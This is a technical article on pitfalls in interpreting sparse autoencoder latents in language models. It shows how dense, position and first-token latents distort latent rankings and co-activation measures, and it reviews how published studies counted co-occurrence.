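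Whether a latent counts as dense also depends on the texts used to measure density. A latent for computer code may be rare in a general corpus but fire on every token of a program. A density limit based on the general corpus won't hide that latent when someone reads the program, even though it doesn't distinguish one line from another.

A latent's measured density also depends on prompt length. Neuronpedia displays latents from the layer 13 SAE using 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, although the SAE's context size is 1,024. If the densities also come from these prompts, a latent that fires only on the BOS token would have a density of 0.8%, compared with 0.1% on 1,024-token prompts. A latent that fires only after the 128th token would have a density of zero.

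### What the search tools offer

Neuronpedia supports some of these corrections:

| Tool | Default order | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Highest activation | Sort by the sum over selected tokens; choose layers |
| Search by token | Number of tokens on which the latent fires | Sort by highest activation or density; set a density limit; hide the BOS token |
| Attribution graphs | – | Remove latents with little influence |

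A simple way to leave out the BOS token is to select specific tokens in Neuronpedia's text search. In the documentation's example, a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, selecting the title brings up a latent that activates on "Great". Selecting tokens works best when the selection is small. If a reader selects "ferry", "left" and "Bergen" in the invented example, D ranks first with a sum of 13.8, ahead of A with 11.2. Adding "after" raises A to 16.0 and leaves D unchanged, so A, a dense latent, ranks first again.

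Sorting latents by the number of tokens they fire on favours dense latents, but it can work well for a text with one continuous topic. When Lin demonstrated the search by token on a text about the Magna Carta, the top latent fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. This search covers one set of latents at a time, so comparing layers takes several searches.

An attribution graph shows how latents influence one another and the model's output. Neuronpedia's file format for these graphs includes a threshold for removing latents based on their influence rather than their density. A position latent that strongly affects the next token would therefore stay in the graph, though its firing might be unrelated to the prompt's topic.

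None of these filters corrects a misleading label. One Neuronpedia page for layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B describes a latent as "references to positional terms". The tokens it promotes most are forms of the word "position", including the Spanish "posición", but a reader who sees only the label might take it for a position latent. The page gives a density of 0.214% but has no stored examples of activations, so the reader would have to run new texts to see what activates the latent.

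### Changing the input

Running an altered prompt can show what a latent responds to when a ranking can't. If B tracks position in the sentence, C responds to the first position and D responds to boats, they should behave as follows:

| Change to the ferry sentence | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated sentence after the BOS token | Similar values on the same words | Stays on the BOS token | Still peaks on "ferry" |
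| Remove the BOS token | Similar values | Moves to "The" | Still peaks on "ferry" |
| Replace "ferry" with "train" | Similar values | Exactly the same | Falls sharply |
| Shuffle the words | Keeps rising from left to right | Stays on the BOS token | Moves with "ferry" |

Adding a sentence in front of the prompt shows whether a position latent tracks distance from the start of the context or from the start of the sentence. If B tracked distance from the start of the context, its values would change by an amount that depends on the length of the added sentence. Without a BOS token, first-token latents would move to the new opening word, as they did for Bondielli and colleagues.

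Text added before the prompt must not change the prompt's meaning, which is difficult. Adding "The forecast was wrong" would probably activate latent E, and adding "He began to read the story aloud" would make the ferry part of a story. Even a harmless sentence introduces an earlier topic, which might switch the active half of a context-binding pair. It also moves the ferry sentence out of the earliest positions, where many SAEs have little training data, so a change could come from better reconstruction rather than from what the added text says. Trying several additions of the same length helps, because a result that depends on one particular addition is probably caused by its content.

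If removing the BOS token makes C disappear instead of moving to "The", C depends on that special token and not merely on being first. This is the more likely result in a model like Mistral 7B. Removing the token can also change the activations on every later word, and the SAE may not have been trained on inputs without it. The test is therefore useful for identifying C, but not for deciding what D and E mean.

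The opposite test is to add a BOS token to a prompt that lacks one. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add one by default, so *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* puts the model's end-of-text token in front instead. If the first word has a strange list of latents that disappears when this token comes before it, the word's position probably caused them.

Replacing "ferry" with "train" keeps every other word in place, provided both are single tokens. Activations before the replaced word are identical in both versions because of the causal mask. C therefore cancels completely when the reader subtracts one list from the other, and B should nearly cancel. If A also nearly cancels, it doesn't depend much on whether the text mentions a ferry.

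*Predictive Prompt Analysis* (2025) uses a similar subtraction to find latents related to a programming task. One prompt asks the model for an example of a named code structure, and the other asks for an example without naming one. Ranking latents by the difference helps remove generic ones, such as those for Python code or the word "write". But leaving out the name moves the words after it to earlier positions, so position latents may survive the subtraction. Replacing the name with an equally long neutral phrase would avoid this.

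Subtraction also removes latents that fire equally on both prompts, even if they respond to the content of the text. A latent for public transport would fire on both "ferry" and "train" and disappear from the comparison. When a latent differs between the prompts, a single pair of words can't show which difference between the words is responsible. If D responds to boats, it should also fire on "ship" but not on "bus".

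Larger sets of prompts can mislead in the same way. Smith and colleagues compared latents on harmful and harmless requests and found that one of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the latent separated the sets for a reason unrelated to harm.

**Shuffled words.** Shuffling separates a word from its place. A systematic version is to rotate the seven words of the ferry sentence, moving the first word to the end each time and keeping the full stop last. After seven prompts, every word has stood in every place once. The activation of a latent on word $w$ in place $p$ can then be written approximately as

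$$f(w,p) \approx m + a_w + b_p$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_w$ is the effect of the word and $b_p$ is the effect of the place. For B, nearly all the variation should be in $b_p$, and for D it should be in $a_w$.

Rotation leaves most words next to their old neighbours, so it only partly removes the effect of context. A random shuffle removes more, but the model may treat the result as garbled text, which can activate additional latents. Both methods keep words like "ferry" and "storm", so neither separates a word from the topic. A latent that responds to the whole situation might therefore stay active, while one that depends on grammar might stop activating even though it was accurate for the original sentence.

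Ronge and colleagues put nonsense words before "coffee", and one coffee latent in layer 18 still fired, so it seems to respond to the word itself. A latent in layer 17 depended more on context. It fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which suggests that it carries the topic of coffee over to other words.

The simplest way to test whether a latent responds to a word alone is to remove the rest of the sentence. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) does this for every token in the vocabulary, running each one directly after a BOS token and recording which latents activate strongly. If D fires on "ferry" in this test, the word alone is enough to activate it.

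If the latent doesn't fire, the result is harder to interpret. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that doesn't fire on "coffee" alone. It fires after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Testing only the word "coffee" would have shown that the label was incomplete, but not what the latent responds to.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many latents fail to activate on shortened versions of their own example texts. The paper therefore studies only latents that still fire on at least 90% of their shortened examples. This filter and another that removes very rare latents together excluded 51% of the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 79% in those with about a million. So if D stopped firing after an edit to the ferry sentence, the edit might have removed context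 that D needs, even if D responds to boats.

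## How do they distort counts of which latents fire together?

Researchers also run many texts through an SAE and count which latents fire on the same tokens, to look for related groups. Dense latents distort these counts more than they distort the list of active latents for a single token. Suppose a token has 84 active latents and 21 of them are dense, which is plausible for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. The dense latents make up a quarter of the list, but 1,533 of its 3,486 pairs, or 44%, include at least one of them.

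Activation is also spread very unevenly across latents in other SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compares hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents each. In these SAEs, the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some they supply more than 30%.

### Four measures and five pairs

Take $N$ tokens. Latent $i$ fires on $n_i$ of them, latent $j$ on $n_j$, and both fire on $n_{ij}$, which is the joint count. Three other measures adjust this count for how often each latent fires:

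$$J = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{PMI} = \log_2\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j}$$

$$\phi = \frac{N\,n_{ij} - n_i\,n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\;n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

The Jaccard index, $J$, is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the joint count with $n_i n_j/N$, the count expected if the latents were independent. PMI is 0 bits when the two counts are equal, and each doubling of the joint count adds one bit. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros that record the tokens on which each latent fires.

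The table applies the measures to five invented pairs. The last pair comes from 128,000 tokens and the others from 100,000.

| Pair | Joint count | Jaccard | PMI (bits) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, densities 0.4 and 0.35 | 14,000 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Density 0.001 each, always together | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Antipodal, density 0.4 each, never together | 0 | 0 | $-\infty$ | −0.67 |
| Fire more often late in the context | 34,000 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
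| Always fire on the first token, rarely elsewhere | 1,000 | 0.80 | 6.7 | 0.89 |

### Dense latents as hubs

The independent pair has 140 times the joint count of the two rare latents that always fire together, because latents that fire independently on 40% and 35% of 100,000 tokens are expected to fire together on $0.4 \times 0.35 \times 100{,}000 = 14{,}000$ of them. This joint count is not evidence of a relationship, and PMI and phi are both correctly zero.

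In a graph of latents, raw counts turn every dense latent into a hub. In 100,000 tokens, a latent with density 0.4 should fire together with an unrelated latent of density 0.001 about 40 times, while two unrelated latents of density 0.001 should fire together 0.1 times. If a researcher draws an edge wherever the joint count is at least 10, the dense latent will be connected to almost every latent with a density well above 0.00025.

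Dividing by the count of the rarer latent doesn't remove the distortion. The web application for *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups latents into families and shows how often a specific "child" latent fires together with a more general "parent". (The "dense" in the title refers to text embeddings, not latents.) If the parent fires on 40% of texts, an unrelated child gets a value of about 0.4. The application draws denser latents as larger nodes, so a user can see which parents may have inflated values. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) considered a similar measure but mainly used a form of PMI, partly because so many pairs had high conditional frequencies that it was hard to choose a cut-off.

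Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-activation in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in 2024. They chose the Jaccard index because a few latents were active on very many tokens. The index prevents a dense latent from becoming a hub linked to many rare ones. If one latent fires on 40,000 tokens and another on 100, their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.0025.

But the Jaccard index still tends to be higher when both latents are dense. Two independent latents of density $p$ have an expected index of $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.0005 for a density of 0.001 and 0.25 for a density of 0.4. Suppose two latents each fire on 100 tokens and share 30 of them. Their PMI of 8.2 bits shows that they are clearly related, but their Jaccard index is only 0.18, below the 0.23 of the unrelated dense pair in the table. Linking latents by this index can therefore connect the dense ones into a large group that has no common meaning.

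Some hubs reflect real relationships between latents rather than density. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found seven latents for the days of the week around an eighth that fires when the token has no space before the day's name. On its own, this hub looks like another latent for Tuesday. Its role becomes clear only from the latents that fire with it, which is a good argument for studying co-activation. A researcher can test whether a hub is real by calculating its PMI with each neighbour, which will be near zero if density alone created the hub.

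PMI has the opposite weakness of exaggerating coincidences between very rare latents. Suppose 5,000 latents each fire once in 100,000 tokens. Of their about 12.5 million pairs, about 125 will fire on the same token by chance. Each of those 125 pairs has a PMI of 16.6 bits, well above the 10 bits of the pair that fires together 100 times.

*Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), which has the related problem of choosing which adjacent symbols to merge into tokens, uses a standardised score instead:

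$$z = \frac{n_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad E_{ij} = \frac{n_i\,n_j}{N}$$

(The original formula adds a small constant under the root.) At a given PMI, $z$ grows with the expected count, so a well-supported pair outranks a poorly supported one. But $z$ doesn't solve the problem for latents that always fire together. If both have density $p$, their $z$ is $\sqrt{N}\,(1-p)$, which is close to $\sqrt{N}$ for all rare latents, so the accidental pairs and the pair with 100 joint firings all score about 316. Requiring a minimum joint count, such as 10, removes the accidental pairs but also any real pair too rare to reach it.

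### One quantity counted as two rivals

The latents in the table's antipodal pair represent the two signs of one quantity, but their phi of −0.67 could be mistaken for evidence that they represent opposed concepts. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most dense latents have an antipodal partner.

For two latents of equal density $p$ that never fire together, phi is $-p/(1-p)$. This is −0.67 at a density of 0.4 but only −0.001 at a density of 0.001. A list of the pairs with the most negative phi will therefore contain almost only dense latents, even if many pairs of rare latents also never fire together.

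Most graphs keep only positive associations, so the two halves of a pair have no edge between them and can end up in different clusters. If two signed quantities tend to rise and fall together, their positive halves will form one group and their negative halves another. A reader could easily mistake the groups for two topics, although both describe the same two quantities.

### Early and late groups

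In the table's fourth pair, each latent fires with probability 0.2 in the first half of the context and 0.8 in the second. Given the position, one latent's firing has no connection with the other's. Both latents have an overall density of 0.5, so the independence formula predicts 25,000 joint firings, but the expected number is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.2^2 + 50{,}000 \times 0.8^2 = 34{,}000$$

The general reason is that the covariance between two latents has two parts:

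$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j \mid \text{position})\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(r_i, r_j\big)$$

$a_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is its firing rate at each position. In this example the first part is zero and the second is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. Dividing by $0.5 \times 0.5$ gives the phi of 0.36. A significance test doesn't help, because position causes the 9,000 extra joint firings, and there are far too many of them to be chance.

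A latent with the reverse pattern, 0.8 and then 0.2, has a phi of −0.36 with both of these. Many position latents will therefore form one group for early tokens and another for late ones. Latents for content can join either group. A latent for greetings will join the early group if the corpus contains many letters, and one for bibliographies will join the late group if it contains many papers.

### The first-token clique

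The last pair in the table comes from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each latent always fires on the first token and on 0.1% of the others, so it fires 1,000 times at the start of a sequence and about 127 times elsewhere. If the two latents are unrelated on the other tokens, they fire together almost only on the first token. Excluding first tokens reduces the expected joint count to 0.13 and phi from 0.89 to about 0.

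The same two latents would have a phi of about 0.49 in sequences of 1,024 tokens, because a larger share of their firings would be on ordinary tokens. The apparent strength of the relationship therefore depends on context length.

The latents that fire on the first token are all linked to one another, forming a clique. A clique of 100 latents has 4,950 edges. An SAE trained without BOS tokens may activate far more than 100 latents on a BOS token.

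Clarke and colleagues ran into this problem in Gemma 2 2B. To split their graph into clusters, they raised the minimum Jaccard index for an edge until no cluster had more than 200 latents. The BOS token caused so much co-activation that the minimum ended up very high. If edges of 0.80 join 300 latents, the minimum has to rise above 0.80 to break them up, which also removes every weaker edge in the rest of the graph. The team therefore ignored BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens in Gemma. Their GPT-2 SAEs did not have this problem because the people who trained them had already removed the BOS token.

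Clarke and colleagues generally counted a GPT-2 latent as active only when its activation exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise. Such a threshold doesn't reliably filter out activations on the first token, because they are often among the largest.

### Better baselines and what they cost

Dropping the first token is the simplest correction. It loses 0.8% of the data in sequences of 128 tokens and 0.1% in sequences of 1,024. If the sequences have no BOS token, the lost token is a real word. The correction also misses outliers in other places, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. Excluding tokens by activation norm would catch these, but the cut-off must suit the model and layer.

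To correct for position, a researcher can divide the context into bands and calculate the expected joint count within each one:

$$E_{ij}^{\text{pos}} = \sum_b \frac{n_i^b\,n_j^b}{N^b}$$

where $n_i^b$ is the number of times latent $i$ fires in band $b$, and $N^b$ is the number of tokens in that band. The next table compares this baseline with the ordinary one. It uses two bands for the pair that fires late and one band per position for the first-token pair, and assumes that position does not affect the other pairs.

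| Pair | Observed | Expected, ignoring position | Expected, matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and dense | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Rare, always together | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antipodal | 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Fire more often late | 34,000 | 25,000 | 34,000 |
| Always on the first token | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

With position matched, only the rare pair still has more joint firings than expected. The antipodal pair needs a separate correction.

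Narrower bands remove more of the false covariance but leave fewer firings in each band. If two latents' firing rates change linearly along the context, ten equal bands leave only 1% of the false covariance. A latent with 100 firings has about ten per band, though, which is too few for a reliable phi in each. Adding up the expected counts before computing phi, as the formula does, is more stable than averaging ten separate coefficients. Bands should also be narrower at the start of the context, where the model's position signal changes fastest.

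Matching can remove real relationships between latents. In a corpus made up only of letters, latents for greetings and for people's names may fire together because letters open with "Dear Anna". If every letter does this at the same position, the expected count equals the observed one and the results no longer show the relationship. Matching on distance from the start of the context does not remove effects of position within a sentence. Removing those requires bands based on distance from the last full stop.

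A shuffle gives the same baseline as bands one position wide, along with an estimate of how much the joint count varies by chance:

1. Take documents of equal length, each starting at position one.
2. For each latent separately, move its whole row of activations from each document to another document chosen at random, without changing any positions.
3. Count the joint firings again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and compare the real count with the results.

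Each latent keeps its density, preferred positions and lengths of active stretches, and loses only its connection with the other latents in the same document.

Long active stretches distort these counts because neighbouring tokens are not independent observations. If two unrelated latents each fire on half of 100,000 tokens, independently from one token to the next, their phi should typically differ from zero by about 0.003. If they fire in stretches that average 50 tokens, as a context-binding latent might, the typical difference is about 0.016. A standard test that treats tokens as independent would then make many unrelated pairs look related.

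Shuffling takes much more computation than a formula, since there may be millions of pairs to recount. It also works poorly on packed sequences, where a document can begin anywhere in the block. If two latents fire together more often than in the shuffled counts, that can still be because they share a topic. Latents for ferries and for storms may fire together because shipping news mentions both subjects, even if the model never uses the latents together.

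The remedy for antipodal pairs is to replace the two activations with one signed value, $f_i - f_j$, and correlate that with the other latents. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they compared a pair's combined activation with the model's uncertainty. They also tested only one latent from each pair to avoid counting the same direction twice.

Counting the pair as active whenever either half fires is a poor alternative. Two latents with density 0.4 each would become one with density 0.8. A content latent that fires only when the positive half is active has a PMI of 1.3 bits with that half, but only 0.3 bits with the merged latent. The signed value preserves which half fired, but it can't be entered in a table of joint counts. Merging is also a mistake if the two latents represent separate features that happen to be mutually exclusive, and their directions alone aren't enough to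 rule this out.

### How published studies counted

Two studies from 2024 came before most of the evidence on dense latents. One is by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom. In the other, *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied packed chats) asked whether latents that fire together in Gemma 2 2B also have similar decoder directions.

Later studies have more practical aims. Jiang and colleagues look for unexpected correlations in collections of text. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) look for groups of latents that represent a country or a relation such as "capital city". In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) turn a biology textbook into a graph of concepts.

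| Study | Counted within | Measure | First token | Dense or generic latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Blocks of 256 tokens | Five measures, mainly phi | Not stated | No filter stated |
| Clarke and colleagues | Single tokens | Jaccard | Excluded in Gemma | Kept |
| Deng and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt | Correlation of activations | BOS excluded | Removed above density 0.01 |
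| Jiang and colleagues | Documents | Normalised PMI | Not stated | No density limit stated |
| Winnicki and colleagues | Sentences up to chapters | Jaccard | Not stated | Removed by comparing textbooks |

None of these studies mentions a correction for position where it describes its counting.

Counting within a block or document instead of a token makes many more latents look dense. A latent that fires independently on 1% of tokens would appear in 92% of 256-token blocks. How connected such latents look then depends heavily on the measure of co-occurrence. Suppose one latent appears in 99.9% of blocks and another in 10%, always together with the first. Their overlap coefficient, which is the joint count divided by the smaller of the two counts, is 1, so the common latent becomes a hub. Their phi coefficient is only 0.01, so under phi the common latent is almost isolated.

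This may be partly why Li and colleagues found the best match between co-activation and geometry when they used phi. However, they counted only activations above 1, so some dense latents would have counted as active less often. They found a group of latents for code and mathematics with all five of their measures.

The BOS token could also have affected their results. They used up to four blocks from each document, so at least a quarter of the blocks began with a first token. If these tokens stayed in the data, two unrelated latents that fire on all of them and in 5% of the other blocks would have a phi of about 0.83. But the groups they found corresponded to code and mathematics, short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. A first-token clique can't explain that pattern, although one of the groups could still contain such a clique.

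Counting by document has a surprising advantage. Jiang and colleagues record whether a latent fires anywhere in a text and calculate

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\text{PMI}}{-\log_2(n_{ij}/N)}$$

where $N$ is now the number of documents. The result ranges from −1 to 1. A latent that fires on every first token is present in every document, so its NPMI with any other latent is zero and no clique forms. The cost is that a latent with a real topic is lost if it also fires on the BOS token. The "monetary values" latent in Llama Scope would count as present in every text, whether or not the text mentions money.

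When latents are counted per document, document length distorts the counts just as position does for single tokens. For example, suppose two independent latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens, in a corpus where half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 2,000. Each latent appears in about 10% of the short documents and 86% of the long ones. This difference alone gives the pair an NPMI of 0.51, not far below the threshold of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used in one of their evaluations. Cutting all texts to the same length avoids the problem but discards the ends of long documents.

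Co-occurrence counts are even harder to interpret when the window is a whole chapter. Winnicki and colleagues count a latent as present in a chapter if it appears in at least one sentence. Two unrelated latents that each appear in 5% of sentences have a Jaccard index of about 0.03 across sentences. In chapters of 200 sentences, both would appear in almost every chapter, and the index across chapters would be close to 1.

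Partly for this reason, Winnicki and colleagues filter the latents before they build the graph. They keep latents that are more typical of the biology book than of a history and a geology textbook, or that concentrate in particular chapters, and then examine the evidence for each remaining latent. Comparing books should remove most position latents, which behave much the same in all three. However, the filter favours latents that concentrate in particular chapters, which makes it less impressive that the finished graph recovers the chapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they use chapter information in the filtering, though not in the layout of the graph.

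Deng and colleagues use a density limit of 0.01, which they describe as Neuronpedia's standard for sparse, interpretable latents. This removes latents like A and B in the ferry sentence, but a position latent that fires at only ten of 1,024 positions has a density just below the limit, so it would be kept. They also remove dense latents only after selecting the latents that are among the five strongest on at least one token. If dense latents take four of the five places on a token, only one is left for a latent about the content.

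They then connect latents in neighbouring layers whose activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. This threshold is easier to reach when the prompt has only a few dozen tokens. If two latents each fire on a single token and it is the same one, their correlation is exactly 1. This could connect a latent for the country with one for capitalised words if both fire only on the word "China".

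Li and colleagues compared their groups of latents with randomly reassigned labels and random directions. On their two tests, the match between the groups and the geometry was 954 and 74 standard deviations better than chance. This rules out chance as the explanation, but it doesn't show that shared meaning explains the match, since latents that fire together on first tokens or at similar positions may also have similar directions.

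Clarke and colleagues found that the rate of co-activation falls as SAEs get larger. Most of this drop would happen even if the relationships between latents stayed the same. If an average of 30 latents still fire on each token while the dictionary grows from 12,288 to 49,152 latents, the average pair fires together about 16 times less often. A more informative measure is how many pairs fire together more often than they would if latents were independent. This number also fell in larger SAEs, which supports their view that larger dictionaries have more independent latents.

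Jiang and colleagues tested their method by adding ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered all the planted correlations. For real comments and web text, they had a language model judge which texts had each property, then recalculated the correlations from those judgments. A false correlation caused by the BOS token should not appear in the recalculated results, because the language model isn't given the latents. A false correlation caused by document length might still appear, since long texts are more likely to have any given property.

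Deng and colleagues also changed the activations. When they switched off the group for one country and amplified the group for another, Gemma 2 2B answered questions about capitals, currencies and languages as if they concerned the second country in 96% of cases on average. The success rate was 75% for a similar test with translations and 48% for one with verbs. So these groups affect what the model writes, and counts of which latents fire together could not have shown this. But the team changed each group as a whole, and a latent that fires on the same token could be in the group without contributing anything. Finding such latents would require leaving out one latent at a time and repeating the test.
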